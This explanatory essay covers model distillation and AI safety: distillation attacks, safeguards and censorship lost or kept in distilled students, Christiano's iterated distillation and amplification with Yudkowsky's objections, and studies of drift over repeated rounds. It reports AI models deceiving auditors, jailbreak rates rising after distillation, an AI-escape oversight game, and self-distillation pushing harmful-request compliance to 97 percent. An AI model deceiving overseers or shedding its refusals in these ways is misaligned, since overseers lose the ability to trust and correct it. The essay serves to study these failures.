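The developers in these studies could compare a student with its teacher and correct it, but a company that secretly distills a competitor's model may have no interest in doing so. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It argued that models built this way are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that keep Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

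*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The three US security agencies also advise American companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, so a student could inherit faults that the teacher's owner planted.

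There are good reasons to expect the loss of safeguards that Anthropic describes. Distillers choose what to ask, and according to Anthropic these companies mainly sought reasoning, coding and tool use, so their data would contain few refusals. Distillation also doesn't copy any filters that a company runs around its model. A distiller can also use the teacher to train the student in behaviors the distiller chooses. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write alternatives to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy Chinese censors, probably to teach its own models to avoid such topics.

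In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), Anthropic stated that companies had released distilled models without proportionally robust safeguards. Its example was Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, which it accused of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument and presented no tests of the resulting models. Weak safeguards in a released model also don't show that distillation removed them, because the company may have done little safety training.

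Copying a teacher's refusals may not preserve its safeguards either. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes three small open models trained on a commercial model's safe responses to about 28,000 prompts in many languages, all designed to provoke harmful answers. Jailbreaks then succeeded more often against every student, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Much of the damage came from refusals in borderline cases. Removing these from the training data reduced the decline in safety and sometimes reversed it, although the students still got worse at grade-school math.

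American officials also worry about the reverse case, in which a Chinese teacher passes its political censorship to a Western student. CTGT, an American company that builds models for financial firms, tested this in July 2026, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher on finance problems and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models as the students. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, describes the test in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. The researchers wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a Chinese topic with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores closely matched a sample of human scores.

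On the core political questions, the teacher's answers about China differed from its answers about the matching topics by 45 points. Every student stayed within 1 point of the GPT-OSS model it started from. In an example from Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, a DeepSeek model asked about detention camps for Uyghurs claimed there was no evidence they existed, while the distilled model answered that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

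Gorlla expected this result because the teacher and students had different starting weights and the finance data contained nothing about sensitive topics. Critics of his post called the outcome obvious for the same reasons, and one noted that the training set had only about 200 examples. The small training set alone does not explain the result, since Dang and colleagues' students picked up a habit from even fewer examples, although those students shared their teacher's base model and CTGT's did not.

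The result applies to one teacher and one family of students. It does not show what would happen if the training data included political questions the teacher had evaded, which a student could learn to evade by ordinary imitation. Semafor concludes more broadly that if censorship is easy to strip away, guardrails of all kinds must be too. The experiment does not support this, because the students never had DeepSeek's censorship and CTGT did not test general safety questions.

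Gorlla thinks censorship is most likely to carry over when the student is also built on a Chinese model, and he plans to test this with a Qwen base. But Qwen and DeepSeek models do not share starting weights, so the theoretical argument gives no particular reason to expect subliminal transfer between them. A Qwen base may also evade some questions before distillation, so the test would need to compare the student with the original Qwen model to show whether the DeepSeek teacher added anything.

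## Iterated distillation and amplification

Paul Christiano proposed iterated distillation and amplification, a well-known plan for building safe AI, when he was a researcher at OpenAI. A person works with many copies of a model, and together they form a system that is slower but more capable than one copy. A new model is then trained to match the system's answers. The person works with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats many times. Distillation can weaken a model's refusals or pass on unintended habits, so the plan is safe only if good conduct survives every round.

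### The cycle

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018) presents the plan as a way to avoid a trade-off. A model rewarded for results may discover strategies that no person would think of, but the reward is only a rough measure of what people want. A model that imitates a person is less likely to do something disastrous, but it will not become much more capable than the person.

Her example is a personal assistant. The first model learns to do the job as a human assistant would. It is no better than the human, but it is faster and can run in many copies. In the amplification step, the human can ask one copy to schedule the client's meetings, another to order lunch and another to balance the budget, then combine the results. In the distillation step, a second model learns to make the same decisions quickly on its own.

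The system that the model imitates grows quickly. If the person consults ten copies of the model in each round, the model imitates a team of 11 people after one round and 111 after two. If every step worked perfectly, it would imitate a team of 111,111 after five rounds.

The cycle follows AlphaGo Zero, with the person and the copies of the model in place of the tree search. The rules of Go determine who won, but the only standard for a good answer in Christiano's cycle is how the person splits up questions and weighs the answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transit. Copies of the model could estimate each design's cost, usefulness and risks, while the person decides how much each of these matters. The new model is supposed to learn those value judgments along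 with the skill.

Cotra states two conditions for safety. In amplification, a system made of well-behaved copies must itself behave well. In distillation, the new model must act as the system would have, without acquiring harmful aims or losing anything important that the person values. A third condition, for capability, is that some people must be able to keep solving harder problems by delegating more.

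### How distillation was meant to preserve conduct

*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, raises the worry that imitation loses small details, which might be tolerable once but not after 100 rounds. It answers that imitation only gives each new model a starting point. Most of the safety is supposed to come from further training, in which the amplified system would supply the rewards by judging the model's answers and questioning it about how it reached them.

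The overseer has to be stronger than the model it examines, so the FAQ describes each cycle as producing a model stronger than the last one but much weaker than the amplified system. Because thorough audits take a lot of resources, the overseer would carry them out rarely and at random, with severe penalties.

Suppose a deceptive answer earns an extra reward of 1 when it goes unnoticed, and the overseer audits one answer in 100. If audits always detect deception, the penalty must exceed 99 for deception to lose reward on average. If they detect it half the time, the penalty must exceed 199. No penalty discourages a kind of deception that audits never detect, so the plan depends much more on the quality of the audits than on the size of the penalty.

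The audits in turn depend on whether the model's explanations are true, which the FAQ admits is not guaranteed. The FAQ argues that honest explanations are probably the easiest way to satisfy a thorough examiner, and calls getting understandable descriptions of a model's reasoning a major open problem.

Another safeguard is adversarial testing, in which people or other models search for inputs that make the model behave badly, and trainers then train the model on those inputs. Christiano cared about rare failures because a single one could be irreversible, and he acknowledged that testers would always miss some. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), co-written by Shlegeris, tested the approach on a small scale. The researchers trained a filter to block text that describes injuries and built a tool to help people find examples that got past it.

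The last safeguard is corrigibility, which in the FAQ means that a model tries to help and is extremely cautious about whether it is doing so. After 100 successive delegations, the last person may be working on a badly distorted version of the original task. A corrigible model would ask its overseer whenever it was unsure. Christiano suspects that this trait is simple enough to learn, and that a somewhat corrigible model will try to become more so, so later rounds would strengthen the trait. According to the FAQ, he would be far more pessimistic about the whole plan if this were wrong.

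### Five algorithmic tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested the cycle on five tasks with exact answers. In one, the model gets a rule for rearranging 64 items and must work out where an item will be after the rule has been applied up to 63 times. In the others, it must evaluate a chain of variable definitions, sum a function over many inputs, find the shortest path through a network of 64 points, or find the label of a connected group of points.

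A simple program replaced the person. To find where an item will be after 40 rearrangements, it queries the model for the item's position after 20. If the model outputs "position 7", the program queries it again for where an item in position 7 will be after another 20. The program can look up a single rearrangement itself. The model's answers are random at first, so it can learn to answer only the questions that the program can answer without help. Once the model has learned those, the program can use its answers to solve slightly harder questions, which become the next training examples.

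To reduce the number of calls to the program, the researchers trained another model to imitate how it splits up questions. This took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls per task, whereas a model trained directly on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. The cycle reached similar accuracy with at most a modest slowdown, although it used about twice as much computation per question.

Errors also accumulated as the questions got harder. The model was always less accurate than the system it was copying. That system was in turn slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than the model was at the level below, because it needed several correct answers from the model to produce one of its own. The errors stayed limited, probably because the program could always look up the basic facts and the model kept practicing the easier questions.

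The experiments support the claim that a model can learn to solve problems that its teacher can only split into parts. As Christiano and colleagues point out, they do not test whether people can split up messy real problems. They also do not test either of Cotra's safety conditions, because a model that looks for the shortest path has no opportunity to behave badly.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, raised several objections to the proposal. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) contains these objections and Christiano's replies.

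Yudkowsky first argues that well-behaved parts do not guarantee a well-behaved whole. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle argued that the whole system does not understand Chinese either. Yudkowsky thinks the system could understand Chinese, in which case the person inside has no influence on what it says. Similarly, a large group of agents might carry out a plan that none of them understands, and their good intentions would then have no effect on it.

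His test case is a group of agents who start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and stop working when that day ends. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method of training neural networks, unless they were blindly running a smarter program.

Christiano agrees that well-behaved agents can carry out a harmful process, but replies that harmful aims result from particular pressures during training. He hopes to start with weak agents that have no such aims, combine them without adding those pressures, and repeat. In the comments he adds that he aims to remove the pressures but does not claim to have done so. He thinks the disagreement is mainly about whether difficult thinking can be split into parts, which experiments could help settle.

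In the discussion below the article, one reader thought that a long relay of scientists, each working for a week, could probably match the progress of scientists who work for years. He doubted that ten-minute shifts would work, because nobody would have time to learn what the others had discovered. Christiano answered that a group can also divide up the knowledge, with different people responsible for different parts of one theory.

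Yudkowsky's second objection is about copying, though he finds it promising that an exact imitation of a good person would be as good as the person. With ordinary training, we can check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals. An exact imitation would avoid this problem because it would do nothing the person wouldn't do.

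But he thinks imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. Building a Go program that beats Shusaku, a famous Japanese master, is easier than building one whose play a scholar could not tell from his. A model that could imitate a person exactly would therefore probably be smarter than any person, and developers would need a way to trust it before using it to build trustworthy AI.

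If the copy is inexact, the way it differs matters. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano that was exactly like him except for being five IQ points less intelligent. A copy that merely seems human to human judges could have any fault that those judges cannot detect. These errors also compound over the cycle, because each new model is an imperfect copy of a system made of imperfect copies. Yudkowsky says he would need reason to believe that goodness survives both kinds of error.

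Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is implausible and says his plan does not depend on it. He expects imperfect copies to make many mistakes, and hopes to train them so that less capable copies are still well-meaning. He therefore relies on an overseer with insight into the model's reasoning, perhaps through an explanation model that shares the model's weights, and on methods for preventing rare failures. If either proved impossible, he writes, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

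Christiano had once suggested training a million models and discarding those that made unfaithful predictions, but by 2018 he had become pessimistic about this method. He considered even a tenfold slowdown close to fatal, because less careful developers would get ahead. Yudkowsky still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

### Loss over repeated rounds

Small losses can compound over repeated rounds of distillation. If each round keeps 99 percent of some property, such as the tendency to admit mistakes, and nothing restores what is lost, about 82 percent remains after 20 rounds (0.99²⁰). If each round keeps 95 percent, about 36 percent remains.

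| Kept in each round | Left after 5 rounds | Left after 20 rounds | Left after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% | 36.6% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 35.8% | 0.6% |

The result depends most on the assumption that nothing repairs the loss. If oversight restores a tenth of whatever is missing in each round, the property levels off at about 91 percent. By proposing audits and hoping for corrigibility, Christiano is in effect claiming that such repair happens.

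The calculation also assumes that the rate of loss stays constant, but a less careful model may be a worse overseer for the next one. If the loss starts at 1 percent and doubles every round, only about 18 percent is left after seven rounds. Finally, 82 percent could mean either that the last model behaves well in 82 percent of situations or that there is an 82 percent chance that the property has survived intact. Testers will probably notice the problem in the first case, but in the second a single model may pass or fail completely.

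Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculated the chance that a similar chain succeeds. In their chain, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so they multiplied the stages' probabilities of success. They estimated each probability from the Elo scores of language models that played games as an overseer or as an opponent trying to evade it.

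Adding stages narrows the ability gap at each one but creates more chances to fail. Suppose the task favors the overseer by 400 Elo points, the final model is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, and both sides gain skill at the same rate. A single stage then succeeds half the time. With two stages, each succeeds 76 percent of the time, and both succeed 58 percent of the time. With ten stages, all of them succeed 31 percent of the time.

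At a 400-point gap in general ability, the estimated success rates were 51.7 percent for judging a debate, 13.5 percent for identifying the villain in the party game Mafia, 10.0 percent for finding a hidden flaw in code, and 9.4 percent for preventing an AI's escape in a role-played scenario. The games are much simpler than real oversight, and the code flaws, for example, were often obvious to people. The chain also has no distillation step and no way to repair a failure at an earlier stage.

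Two studies from 2026 trained models repeatedly on models' own outputs. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, flattery or contempt for people. It then trained a series of models, each on text written by the one before. In most of these experiments, every new model started from the same original weights, so the trait could pass from one model to the next only through the text.

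The traits usually faded or stayed about the same. With enough training text, one trait, a gushing mystical tone, lasted for at least 20 rounds. This suggests the loss per round can be close to zero, although results varied sharply with small changes in the data. Superstitious optimism grew stronger in some runs that started with 24 examples, but with 26 it had almost disappeared by the sixth round. When models learned from free-form documents instead of chats, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs, and the text usually became less coherent as it did.

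The results changed when Roe and colleagues trained each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to those of the original model. Traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, when each round continued from the previous weights, but this growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original weights.

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found a much worse outcome. They repeated context distillation with the same model as teacher and student, so each updated student became the next teacher. They trained on 20 harmful requests that the original models refused or answered safely, and added harmless text such as "I like Owls" or "Excellent" to the teacher's prompt.

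With "Excellent" and teacher-written training answers, compliance with harmful requests on a separate test rose from 31 to 97 percent for Qwen3 14B and from 26 to 94 percent for Phi-4 14B. Both models kept their mathematical ability. A simulated user who praised the refusals also raised Qwen3's compliance, to as much as 64 percent. Telling the teacher not to help with the request did not have this effect. The increase was larger in larger models, reaching 64 percentage points for one with 32 billion weights.

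Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the extra text slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few words, and that repeated training amplifies the change. The first few words also mattered in the agents whose refusals faded during ordinary training. The headline numbers come from the worst point in training, before the models began producing nonsense. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause the problem, but harmless requests that the researchers selected to cause it did.

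This training had no overseer, so it tests what happens to the cycle without Christiano's safeguards. The loss can speed up from round to round, and the answers in the first round can be entirely safe. In both studies, drift was strongest when weights carried over between rounds. A developer might reduce drift by training each new model from the same starting weights on the latest system's answers, but neither study tested this with a system that grew more capable each round.

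### What an overseer can still read

Distillation also removes evidence that an overseer could use to detect a loss. Before distillation, the person in the transit example can read every question sent to a copy and every answer it returns. She might notice that one copy estimated maintenance costs from a city with a very different climate and ask another copy to redo the estimate.

If the new model trains on the whole exchange, it can write out similar questions and answers as reasoning. A person can read this text, but the model's answer may not depend on it, as with the students that wrote verdicts unrelated to their own evidence. If the model trains only on final answers, it may name the better design without writing out any reasoning. Christiano and colleagues trained their models this way and describe the split into parts as "discarded as an artifact of training". They consider this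 useful because a model may find a more efficient method than its teacher's.

Repeated rounds make the loss much larger. With ten copies per round, the system that trains the fifth model stands in for a team of 111,111 people. A team of real people would leave a record of 111,110 questions with answers. The person in the fifth round sees only ten of these, because the work of thousands of imagined assistants is now contained in each copy's weights. She can ask the copies to explain themselves, but their explanations may not match how they reached their answers.

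Current plans still use AI to help people judge AI. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this amplified oversight. For example, two copies of a model could show a human judge flaws in each other's answers, and the judge would then penalize flaws he might have missed alone. The judge can read this criticism during training, but the finished model does not have to produce any.

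DeepSeekMath-V2 is a working system with a similar cycle, in which a proof checker and a proof writer improved in alternating rounds. Its meta-verifier provided the kind of oversight Christiano wanted. But drift is much easier to detect in mathematical proofs than in a model's conduct, because proofs have a definite standard of correctness.

*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) returns more directly to Christiano's idea. It proposes using reinforcement learning, with a checker that scores the final solution, to train a reasoning model to split hard tasks into parts that a human-level AI can solve. The aim is to keep people involved as the system grows stronger. People can inspect the parts if the finished model still writes them out in use, but later distilling it to answer directly, to save computation, would remove them again.
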